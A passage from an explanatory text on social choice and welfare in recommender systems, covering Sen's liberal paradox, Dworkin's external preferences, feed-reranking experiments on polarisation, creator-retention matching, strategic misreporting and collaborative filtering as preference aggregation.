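Users' concern about what others see can also be negative. Suppose an item is worth 3 to Nadia, but two other users each lose 2 if she sees it. Showing it to her changes the total by 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so a designer who maximises the sum withholds it, even though the other two would never have to see it themselves. On a large platform, very weak disapproval is enough to outweigh Nadia's gain, because a million users who each lose 0.00001 lose 10 in total.

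The result is worse if the two users resent Nadia's enjoyment in general. If each loses 2 whenever she gains 3, aᵢⱼ is −2/3 for both, and her weight is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. An item that lowers her utility by 3 then adds 1 to the total, so a designer maximizing the total should show it to her. Salehi-Abari and colleagues exclude negative concern from their model and acknowledge that the model therefore cannot represent spite or envy.

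### Sen's liberal paradox

One might try to protect Nadia by giving each user the final say over their own feed. In 1970, Sen proved that even a very modest version of this principle can conflict with unanimity. His example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. It works equally well with a racy item that a platform can show to nobody, to a prude or to a lewd user:

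| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody sees it | The prude sees it | The lewd user sees it |
| Lewd user | The prude sees it | The lewd user sees it | Nobody sees it |

The prude would rather endure the item than let the lewd user enjoy it. The lewd user would like to see the item but would prefer that the prude have to see it.

Comparing the feeds in pairs produces a cycle. The choice between the prude and nobody affects only the prude's feed, and the prude prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "prude". The choice between the lewd user and nobody affects only the lewd user's feed, and the lewd user prefers to see the item, so "lewd user" ranks above "nobody". But both would rather the prude saw it than the lewd user, so by unanimity "prude" ranks above "lewd user".

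Sen's theorem generalises the example. No rule that works for every set of rankings can simultaneously respect unanimity, give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, and always avoid cycles. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's theorem does not depend on independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Knowing how strong the preferences are does not remove the conflict either. Suppose the prude's utilities are 4 if nobody sees the item, 2 if the prude sees it and 0 if the lewd user does. The lewd user's utilities are 0, 4 and 3 in the same order. The totals are 4, 6 and 3, so there is no cycle, but maximizing the total means showing the item to the prude, who did not want to see it.

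Boutilier and colleagues, citing Sen, warn that there can be philosophical reasons to doubt even the principle of unanimity. Here the two users agree only because each cares about what the other sees. A defender of unanimity could say that they should be free to make a deal in which the prude views the item and the lewd user gives it up. But each would be tempted to break the deal, so the platform would have to keep showing the item to the prude, who doesn't want it, and withholding it from the lewd user, who does. A designer should not assume such a deal on users' behalf, though two adults may make one themselves.

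### Should a designer ignore some preferences?

In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as those based on malice, envy or resentment. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone and so cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another. If the two users resent Nadia, their losses no longer count and she gets the item. Kind preferences still count, so Rosa's fans double her weight as before. The proposal may not help with Sen's example, because the prude may sincerely believe that the item would harm the lewd user.

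In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a broader proposal based on a distinction between *personal preferences*, about what one gets oneself, and *external preferences*, about what others get. He objected to counting external preferences, even kind ones, because doing so makes people's chances depend on how much others like or respect them. In one of his examples, nonswimmers support a new swimming pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own, which Dworkin called a form of double counting.

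Under Dworkin's rule, Rosa and Sam both have a weight of 1 and Sam gets the slot. Sen's cycle also disappears. The prude's only personal preference is not to see the item, and the lewd user's is to see it, so showing it to the lewd user is best for both. On their full preferences, however, both would prefer that the prude see it instead.

In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin defended filtering the preferences that go into the calculation instead of relying only on rights to block bad results. Part of his argument was that people disown some of their wants, so respecting a person does not require satisfying all of them. Someone who is ashamed of begrudging Nadia her item may be glad if the designer ignores the grudge. This argument does not apply to people who endorse their hostility, as the prude may.

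One objection to all these proposals is that the two users' suffering may be real. If they lie awake because Nadia is enjoying herself, ignoring their distress means giving up the idea that everyone's welfare counts. A defender can answer that the two users could stop caring about Nadia's feed, whereas she cannot enjoy the item without seeing it. That answer has some force, but people cannot always choose what upsets them.

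The numbers also do not show why people object. Suppose the item reveals the home address of the two users who lose 2. They have good reason to keep Nadia from seeing it, although their preference is about someone else's feed. The designer can account for this by describing the outcome more fully, so that the harm of strangers turning up at the two users' door counts in their own local utility. But the designer needs to know the reason for the objection, which clicks and ratings do not reveal. A company that can dismiss preferences as malicious could also use this power against its critics.

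Another drawback of Dworkin's rule is that it excludes most societal utility. A user's wish that vendors be treated fairly, which Stray and colleagues would count, is an external preference. So is a wish for less hostile politics, except to the extent that hostility affects the user's own life. A designer who follows Dworkin but adds a penalty on polarisation ignores the users' concern for society while acting on the designer's own.

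The most defensible compromise is to count how other people's feeds affect a person's own life, but not that person's disapproval of what another adult sees. Widely shared concerns about society can enter the welfare objective as an explicit term, with a weight that people can see and dispute. This approach leaves out the pleasure that Rosa's fans take in her success, but it prevents people from gaining influence because they are popular or losing it because others are hostile to them.

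### Experiments with hostile political content

Researchers have begun to test such societal terms on feeds. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) took eight antidemocratic attitudes that political scientists measure in surveys, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. They prompted a language model to score political posts on each attitude, then moved high-scoring posts down a prepared feed. This lowered participants' hostility towards the other party by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no reported loss of engagement.

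In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the feeds of 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For a week, a browser extension intercepted each feed and moved hostile political posts up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more became about 2 degrees colder. Lower exposure also reduced anger and sadness while people were using the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment.

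The effect on engagement is less clear. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog's report on the published study, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but engaged with the posts they saw at slightly higher rates.

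### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. They analysed 9,386 people in the United States who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. A browser extension changed their feeds on all three platforms between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a control group, which kept the platforms' own ranking, or to one of five new rankers. They had selected three of these through a competition and chosen the other two themselves:

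- *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments to favour qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, as scored by Google's Perspective software.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also lowered the scores of items with features such as insults, threats or moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about the parties, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
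- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. This is a form of *bridging-based ranking*, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets, matched to topics in the person's feed.

The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, the difference between how people feel about their own party and the other. The researchers measured it with ratings of warmth towards each party's voters and questions about having friends in each party. They measured user experience by asking whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world.

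The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
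| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between the two parties, about 40 points on average, narrowed by 1.5 points, although this narrowing was significant only at the 10% level. Stray, Baker and colleagues compare the change to reversing about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. They also note that it is similar to the 2-degree change in Piccardi's experiment, but that was a change in warmth towards the other party alone.

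The gap narrowed because people became, on average, slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, though neither change was significant by itself. The index counts both changes as improvements, so a designer who used it as a societal utility would be equally satisfied if people only came to like their own party less, which is a doubtful benefit.

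Several other outcomes did not change significantly:

- mental well-being
- empathy with the other party
- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about the other party's support for violence
- knowledge of the news, even among people who received Add News

General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The null result on violence matters because the risk of violence is one of the main reasons to worry about polarisation. Stray, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between disliking the other party and supporting violence or undemocratic conduct.

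User experience got worse by 0.038 standard deviations across the five rankers. The evidence for this is stronger than for the fall in polarisation, since the estimate is about three times its standard error, compared with just over twice for polarisation. With ten main outcomes in the experiment, the polarisation result could more easily be due to chance. Polarisation did fall under all five rankers in the point estimates, which is some reassurance.

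### What the trade-off looks like

The results for X support the title of the team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. People with Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic became less polarised and spent about half a minute more on X each day, compared with an average of three minutes. They also spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, and their total time across the three platforms did not change significantly. So a change that benefits X might still reduce engagement on Facebook.

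For time, the paper's separate estimates for each ranker are a safer guide than its headline figures. It reports a rise of 0.32 minutes a day on X across all five rankers, but the five separate estimates average only 0.13. The headline figures for all three platforms are almost identical to those for the two Uprank Bridging rankers combined, so they may not describe all five rankers.

More time spent also does not necessarily mean more local utility. People with the Challenging Stereotypes ranker spent longer on X and reported worse experiences. A designer who cares about users and not only about revenue would weigh polarisation against user experience. Add News lowered polarisation by 0.044 and experience by 0.068, so it is worth adopting only if one standard deviation less polarisation is worth more than about 1.5 standard deviations of user experience. For Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic,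 the threshold is about 0.4, and the loss of experience may be zero. On these estimates it is clearly the better choice, since it reduces polarisation almost as much with a quarter of the loss in experience. But the experiment was too small to establish that the rankers differ in their effects on polarisation.

The fall in experience may also be avoidable. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says it had little opportunity to test the rankers with users beforehand. The inserted posts may have displaced ones that people valued, or people may find news about political opponents unpleasant. Better engineering could reduce the problem if the posts were poorly selected. But if people dislike the posts that make them less hostile, local and societal utility do conflict, and the designer has to choose how much weight to give each.

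Even the experience measure mixes local and societal utility. It covers both whether people learned something useful, which concerns their own benefit, and whether they saw content that was "bad for the world", which is a judgement about society. A feed with more news could score lower because it makes people aware of bad things elsewhere, even if it is no worse for them.

The experiment could not measure every effect that belongs in the welfare calculation. The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media, and it changed the feeds of scattered individuals. If a whole platform changed its ranking, users who became less hostile might share less hostile posts, and creators would have reason to write differently. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues more generally that studies of individual users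 miss how ranking changes what people post. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect these effects to increase the benefits, which is plausible but untested. They also did not measure the losses of creators whose posts the rankers replaced, or any benefit to people who use none of the three platforms.

Some users now choose such a feed for themselves. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that by the end of August more than 60,000 people were using MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that takes into account whether posts seem constructive, along with other signals. Letting users choose avoids imposing a societal term on people who do not want it, but their choices can understate how much they value the result. Suppose a platform has a million users, and each user who switches to a constructive feed loses 1 in enjoyment but improves public debate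 by an amount worth 0.00001 to every user, or 10 in total. If everyone switched, each user would gain 10 and lose 1. But a user who considers only their own gains and losses will not switch, because their own switch reduces their enjoyment by 1 and brings them only 0.00001.

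## Maximising expected welfare when users and creators react

A policy's expected welfare depends partly on how people react to it. Creators may give up if too few people see their work, so a recommender that gives every user their favourite today can leave some users worse off next month.

### Six users and three creators

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with six users and three creators. In each period the system sends each user to one creator, and any creator who gets fewer than two users leaves for good. The table shows the utility each user gets from each creator, where ε is a small positive number.

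| User | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 + ε | 1 − ε | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 + ε | 1 − ε |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

*Greedy matching* sends each user to the creator they like best. Creator 1 gets three users, creator 2 gets two and creator 3 gets only user 6. Total utility in the first period is 10 + 2ε. Creator 3 then leaves. User 6 gets no utility from the other two creators, so total utility is 8 + 2ε in every later period.

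The best long-run policy moves the two users who are nearly indifferent. It sends user 5 to creator 3, and because that would leave creator 2 with only one user, it also sends user 3 to creator 2. All three creators stay, and the total is 10 − 2ε in every period. With ε = 0.1, this policy yields 9.8 per period, while greedy matching yields 10.2 in the first period and 8.2 in each later one. The long-run policy is behind by 0.4 after one period and ahead by 1.2 after two.

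Total welfare depends on which users the system moves. Sending user 3 straight to creator 3 would also keep all the creators, but user 3 would then get nothing and the total would be only 9 + ε.

Under the best policy, users 3 and 5 each lose 2ε per period. Mladenov and colleagues call this loss *regret*, the gap between a user's long-run average utility and what they would get from a policy designed for them alone. Maximising the total can make someone's regret large. In another of their examples, creator 2 needs ten users but is the favourite of only nine, and with ε = 0.1 each of the nine gets 0.1 from it. The system can save creator 2 by moving a user who gets 1.4 from creator 1 and 0.6 from creator 2. That user loses 0.8 and the nine gain 0.9 between them, so the total rises by 0.1 while the largest regret rises from 0.1 to 0.8. But regret is a poor guide to who is badly off, since the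 user who moved still gets 0.6, six times as much as any of the nine.

### Choosing which creators to keep

To find the best policy in general, let r_uc be user u's utility from creator c, and x_uc the share of user u's requests that the system sends to creator c. Let ν_c be the number of users creator c needs, and y_c a *viability variable* that is 1 if creator c stays and 0 if not. If each user makes one request per period, the problem is:

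maximise Σ_u Σ_c r_uc x_uc

subject to

- Σ_c x_uc = 1 for every user
- x_uc ≤ y_c for every user and creator
- Σ_u x_uc ≥ ν_c y_c for every creator
- y_c = 0 or 1

The second line stops the system from recommending creators who have left, and the third requires enough users for every creator who stays. The designer decides in advance which creators will stay and recommends only those. Since nobody then leaves, the same plan works in every period. A policy that changes over time may produce more welfare at first, as greedy matching does, but its long-run average cannot be higher.

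The viability variables make the problem hard. With 50 creators, there are more than 10¹⁵ possible sets of survivors. Once the set is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But choosing the set includes, as a special case, *facility location*, the problem of deciding which warehouses to open to serve a group of customers. Facility location is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

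Mladenov and colleagues prove that creators have diminishing returns, meaning that an extra creator adds no more to welfare when many others have already been kept than when few have. An algorithm that builds up the set step by step can therefore guarantee at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best possible welfare. This guarantee is weak, since even greedy matching would meet it in the six-user example with ε = 0.1, where it reaches 84% of the best total. The guarantee also does not cover the method they used in their simulations, which lets each y_c be a fraction, solves the resulting linear program and then rounds the solution. They preferred this method because it was faster and did at least as well in preliminary tests.

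### What the simulations found

In one set of simulations, users and creators were points on a map of topics. A user's utility was minus the distance to the recommended creator, so zero was the best possible score.

| Users' interests | Matching | Average welfare | Surviving creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Greedy | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Spread evenly | Optimised | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Concentrated on popular topics | Greedy | −5.68 | 34.4 |
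| Concentrated on popular topics | Optimised | −3.40 | 42.0 |

The optimised matching removed 40% to 49% of the shortfall from a perfect score. It also raised average utility and kept more creators in simulations built from MovieLens film ratings and Twitter follower lists. Some of the best-off users ended up worse off.

The next table shows how the largest regret depends on how quickly users tire of recommendations within a period. Each recommendation counts γ times as much as the one before, so at γ = 1 they all count equally.

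| γ | Average welfare | Largest regret | Regret divided by welfare | Surviving creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 0.40 | 47.2 |
| 0.51 | 30.4 | 14.2 | 0.47 | 44.8 |
| 1 | 63.6 | 37.9 | 0.60 | 34.2 |

Welfare is lower in the first row only because later recommendations count for less, so the ratio is the better comparison. When a user's tenth recommendation matters little to them, the system can use it to support a struggling creator with almost no loss to the user. A designer who still finds the largest regret too high can subtract a multiple of that regret from the objective and accept lower total welfare.

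This objective does not include creators' own utility, so the system retains creators only as far as users need them. It will let a creator leave if all of that creator's fans have an alternative they like nearly as much. A designer who regards creators as stakeholders has to add their utilities to the sum. A platform that maximises revenue also chooses which creators survive, but by a different standard. In the model in *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026), the platform sends users to a newer creator only if the creator's capability exceeds a threshold, and even then it keeps the creator's following below its natural size.

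### When users leave too

The 2020 model assumes that users stay no matter how badly the system serves them. Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* and find that greedy matching can cause all users and creators to leave the platform.

In a small version of one of their examples, each of six users wants to see two creators per period, and each of three creators needs four viewers to stay. Two users like only creators 1 and 2, and two like only creators 2 and 3. The last two users like all three creators and rank creator 2 first, but one ranks creator 1 second and the other ranks creator 3 second. Greedy matching gives creator 2 six viewers and the others three each, so creators 1 and 3 leave. Only one creator is then left to see, so all the users leave too. If the system had shown the last two users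 creators 1 and 3 instead, every creator would have had four viewers and everyone would have stayed.

The 37% guarantee also no longer holds when both users and creators can leave. Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee any fixed fraction of the best long-run engagement, however small. This is a worst-case result, and a simple method did well in their simulations. It starts with the creators who have the smallest potential audience and gives them as many willing users as possible.

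De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) conclude in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that requiring fair exposure for creators at every step can greatly reduce engagement, whereas requiring it over a longer period can improve the system's performance by keeping creators from leaving. The benefit depends on which creators receive the exposure. Guaranteeing a minimum to every creator also supports those whom no user would miss, and Mladenov and colleagues warn that badly designed minimums can harm users.

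### Why people may not report honestly

All these methods assume that the platform knows how many viewers each creator needs. If the platform has to ask, a creator can gain by lying. Suppose creator 1 in the six-user example falsely claims to need three viewers. The reported needs then add up to seven, but there are only six users, so the best plan based on those reports keeps creators 1 and 2 and drops creator 3. Creator 1 gains a viewer, and users' total utility falls from 10 − 2ε to 8 + 2ε.

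Mechanism design studies whether rules can prevent people from gaining by such lies. Its best-known negative result is the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It covers rules that use people's reported rankings to pick one option without using chance. If people may have any rankings and at least three options can win, then either the rule always picks the same person's favourite or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting.

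For example, in the voting cycle between policies A, B and C, user 1 ranks them in that order. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins if everyone votes honestly, and C is user 1's last choice. But if user 1 pretends to prefer B to A, B wins the first vote and then beats C, so user 1 gets their second choice.

Asking for utilities instead of rankings does not remove the incentive to lie. In the job example, the sum of utilities was 12 if Ana got job P and 11 if Ben got it. Ben could win it by claiming that P was worth 8 to him instead of 6. Economists often deal with this by charging people for the losses they impose on others. If Ben had to pay 5, which is what Ana loses when he takes P, he would pay more than the 4 he gains by lying. This works well in advertising auctions but is much less attractive for job seekers, because willingness to pay depends on wealth and the richer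 applicant could win the job while needing it less.

It is also easier to get users to report their preferences honestly when those preferences have a simple structure. Suppose five users share a feed, and their ideal percentages of news in it are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80. If the platform uses the average, which is 40, the user who wants 60 can claim to want 100 and move the result to 48. If it uses the middle value, which is 30, the same lie changes nothing. When the platform uses the middle value, nobody can gain by lying about their ideal, as long as everyone prefers percentages closer to their own ideal.

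### Asking everyone for everything

A cleverer interface cannot avoid the theorem, because of the *revelation principle*. If some mechanism produces a given result when everyone acts in their own interest, there is also one in which people simply report their preferences, have no reason to lie, and get the same result.

Suppose listeners get the best results from a music app by skipping every other song they like. The designer could build a new app that asks for their tastes and does the skipping for them. If a listener could gain by giving the new app false answers, they could also have gained in the old app by behaving like someone with those false tastes. But we assumed that listeners were already getting the best results they could from the old app, so no one gains by lying to the new one. So if no questionnaire that people answer honestly can achieve a goal, no other design can either.

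The principle simplifies the theory, but Boutilier and colleagues consider such questionnaires completely impractical for recommenders. Ranking 1,000 songs would take at least about 8,500 pairwise comparisons, or nearly twelve hours at five seconds each, and the ranking would not cover sequences of songs. People also misjudge their own preferences, have not yet formed preferences about things they have never come across, and may not want a company to know what they prefer. Platforms therefore have to rely on people's behaviour and their answers to a few well-chosen questions. People who know how the platform will use this information can change what they do or say in ways that mislead it.

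### Creators who choose what to publish

Creators can respond to a policy by changing their work as well as by leaving. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an example in which creator 1 can publish item 1a or item 1b, and creator 2 has only item 2. Each creator wants as many views as possible, and the table shows how satisfied each user would be with each item.

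| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1b | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the system always shows each user the item they like more, 1b gets a view only from user 3, while 1a gets views from users 2 and 3. This rule therefore leads creator 1 to publish 1a, and users' total satisfaction is 2.0 instead of the 2.6 they would have had with 1b.

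Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz then ask whether any system can meet these conditions:

- It never shows users an item that is worthless to them.
- It is equally likely to show a user two items that the user likes equally.
- What it shows one user does not depend on which other users there are, given the items on offer.
- It is more likely to show a user their favourite item than any item they like less.
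- There is always a choice of items from which no creator could gain by switching alone (*stability*).
- It always shows something (*completeness*).

They prove that no system meets all six. The proof uses two creators who can each publish any of three items:

| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| M | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| N | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Suppose one creator publishes L and the other M. The system must show M to user 1 and L to user 2, since the other item is worthless to them. User 3 likes both but prefers M, so the creator of M expects more than 1.5 of the three views. By the same reasoning, N beats M and L beats N, as in rock, paper, scissors. If both creators publish the same item, neither expects more than 1.5 views. Whatever they publish, at least one of them can gain by switching to the item that beats the other's. The switching would stop only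 if the system showed user 3 both items equally often, which the fourth condition forbids.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz give up completeness. Their *Shapley mediator* draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each user and picks at random among the items that would satisfy the user at least that much. If there are none, it shows nothing. A user who rates one item 0.8 and another 0.9 has a 40% chance of seeing the first, a 50% chance of seeing the second and a 10% chance of seeing neither. In the example with items 1a and 1b, creator 1 now expects 1.6 views from 1b and 0.7 from 1a, and so publishes the better item. Users' total satisfaction is 2.145, which is more than 2.0. It is still well below 2.6 because users sometimes see nothing or the item they like less.

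That improvement is not guaranteed. If being shown nothing has zero value for users, both the Shapley mediator and always showing the favourite can give them an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. The results are better for adverts in an app that people would rather use without them, where users always get at least a quarter of the best total.

The case for giving up completeness is also weaker if stability is not essential. Even rock, paper, scissors has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, and a designer can calculate expected welfare from such an equilibrium. Repeatedly changing direction harms creators, but it may harm them less than empty slots harm users.

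The platform's estimates of users' tastes can also influence what creators make. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) models a platform that has noisy data and can pull its estimates towards typical values, which makes them less erratic but less personal. A fair amount of this adjustment can be best for users when content is fixed, but the platform should adjust less when creators compete by tailoring their work to the estimates. Otherwise, creators will cater to tastes that are more alike than users' real ones.

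### Users who steer their own feeds

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem matters most when one decision applies to many people, or when they compete for something scarce. If a feed affects only its reader, and the platform wants to serve that reader, neither has an obvious reason to mislead the other. But users may still hide their tastes if the system misinterprets honest behaviour.

Suppose a user would get 3 units of welfare from watching a cat video but expects that, if they watch it, the next ten videos will all be about cats. Those would give 1 unit each, while a varied selection would give 2 each. Watching gives a total of 13 and skipping gives 20, so the user skips a video they want to see, and the system records that they dislike cats.

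Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for such behaviour with a music player they built. They analysed data from 657 people, who each listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, some read that the algorithm paid most attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it paid most attention to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second. The songs came from the same pool, so the difference was due to what people believed about the algorithm.

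Some participants may just have been trying to be helpful. A separate comparison provides better evidence of planning. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and this group rated 3.6 more songs than the others and quickly skipped 3.0 more, apparently giving up some enjoyment to train the system faster.

People also report doing this outside the laboratory. Nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. Most of the 100 people surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* had deliberately tried to influence their own feeds, and some had tried to influence other people's. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of social media apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They found that people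 deliberately used clicks and skips as signals, often to make a repetitive feed more varied.

Steering can help the platform, since someone who rates more songs provides more information. But a like or a skip means different things under different algorithms, so a designer who estimates utilities from past behaviour and then changes the algorithm may find that the estimates no longer hold. For example, X's published weights count a reply for more than a like, so a user who knows this may reply to a post just to see more posts of that kind. The cat example suggests a partial remedy. If the system allowed for the user's taste for variety, the user could watch the video without spoiling the feed.

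### Choosing among achievable policies

Boutilier and colleagues doubt that recommenders in complex markets will ever fully achieve their target. The welfare function is still useful for comparing available policies, provided the designer calculates welfare after people have reacted. In the example with items 1a and 1b, the ideal total is 2.6, but always showing the favourite leads to 2.0 and the Shapley mediator to 2.145. A designer limited to these two rules should choose the Shapley mediator. Changing the incentives could add up to 0.455 more.

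The platform could also pay creators directly. In the six-user example, it could pay creator 3 to stay, then show every user their favourite. Users would get 10 + 2ε in every period, 4ε more than if the system moved users 3 and 5. The payment is worthwhile if it is less than the value of the extra utility, but it gives other creators a reason to threaten to leave.

Boutilier and colleagues also suggest that platforms give creators more information. A creator with few viewers cannot easily find out whether nobody wants that kind of content, their own work is poor, or too many others make the same thing. The platform often can, and it could publish summaries of unmet demand without revealing any individual's tastes. Creators could then decide for themselves whether to meet that demand.

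A platform needs trials long enough for people's reactions to appear if it is to compare policies after people have reacted. The recommender also reacts, because it learns from what happens during the trial. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign of bedtime reminders meant to reduce late-night use. The campaign led users to respond to content that the system had previously shown them less often, and the system appears to have learned from those responses. Among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, the share of recommendations made up of such content rose by 1% to 2% relative to its earlier level. Engagement rose after the campaign ended.

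Even a long trial can be misleading if it covers only a small share of users. Suppose a platform uses the policy that keeps all three creators and tests greedy matching on 1% of its users. Creator 3 stays because it still gets enough viewers from the other 99%. Users in the trial get their favourites while creator 3 remains available, so greedy matching looks better by 4ε for every six users. The loss appears only after the platform adopts greedy matching for everyone and creator 3 leaves. A more reliable test would compare whole markets, such as countries or language communities, that share few creators or viewers.

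## Collaborative filtering as an aggregation rule

To compare policies by welfare, a designer needs to know how much users would value items that most of them have never seen. *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (Breese, Heckerman and Kadie, 1998) uses the EachMovie film data, in which the average user had rated about 46 of 1,623 titles, or 3%. Collaborative filtering estimates the missing ratings from other people's ratings, so it turns many people's preferences into one ranking, as a voting rule does.

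### From neighbours' ratings to a prediction

Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, describe one of the first systems to do this automatically. Readers of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, rated articles from 1 to 5, and the system assumed that people who had agreed in the past would agree again. It works in three steps:

1. For each other user (a *neighbour*), the system takes the titles that both the neighbour and the recipient have rated and computes the correlation between their ratings. This is 1 if the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they move in opposite directions.
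2. For a title that the recipient has not rated, it works out how far each neighbour's rating lies above or below that neighbour's own average.
3. It averages these differences, using the correlations as weights, and adds the result to the recipient's own average.

In symbols, let Rᵢⱼ be user i's rating of title j, mᵢ user i's average rating, and wₐᵢ the correlation between recipient a and neighbour i. The predicted rating is

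Pₐⱼ = mₐ + Σᵢ wₐᵢ(Rᵢⱼ − mᵢ) / Σᵢ |wₐᵢ|

Suppose Ivo and Lena have not rated film 4, but Jana and Karl have:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 1 | 3 | 5 | ? |
| Lena | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Jana | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Karl | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Everyone's average over the first three films is 3. Ivo's correlation is 1 with Jana and −1 with Karl, so his predicted rating for film 4 is 3 + (2 + 1)/2 = 4.5. Karl's low rating raises the prediction because his tastes are the opposite of Ivo's. Lena's correlations are reversed, so the same two ratings give her a prediction of 1.5.

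The early music recommender Ringo could instead measure similarity by the average squared difference between two users' ratings. *Vector similarity*, which Breese and colleagues tested, treats each user's ratings as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between two users' vectors. Neither measure produces negative weights.

Personal weights make a large difference to accuracy. Breese and colleagues hid one programme from each person's television viewing record and scored methods out of 100 for how high they ranked it. A refined correlation method scored 39, while a list of the most popular programmes, which gives every viewer equal weight, scored 14.

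### Five conditions on a filter

Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, pointed out that a filter of this kind is a preference aggregation rule. The neighbours are the voters, and the options are the titles the recipient has not rated. Unlike a typical election rule, it weights the voters differently for each recipient. Designers had no theoretical reason to prefer a weighted average to other ways of combining ratings, so Pennock, Horvitz and Giles asked which rules satisfy conditions like Arrow's. In the list below, j and k are titles recipient a has not rated.

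- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every possible table of ratings R and gives a prediction for any title that somebody has rated.
- *Unanimity*: if every other user rates j above k, so does the prediction. If Rᵢⱼ > Rᵢₖ for all i ≠ a, then Pₐⱼ > Pₐₖ.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the predicted order of j and k depends only on the ratings of j, of k and of the titles that the recipient has rated. If tables R and R′ agree on all of these, then Pₐⱼ > Pₐₖ exactly when P′ₐⱼ > P′ₐₖ.
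- *Scale invariance*: the predicted order stays the same if each user's ratings change to R′ᵢⱼ = αᵢRᵢⱼ + βᵢ, where αᵢ is positive and may differ between users.
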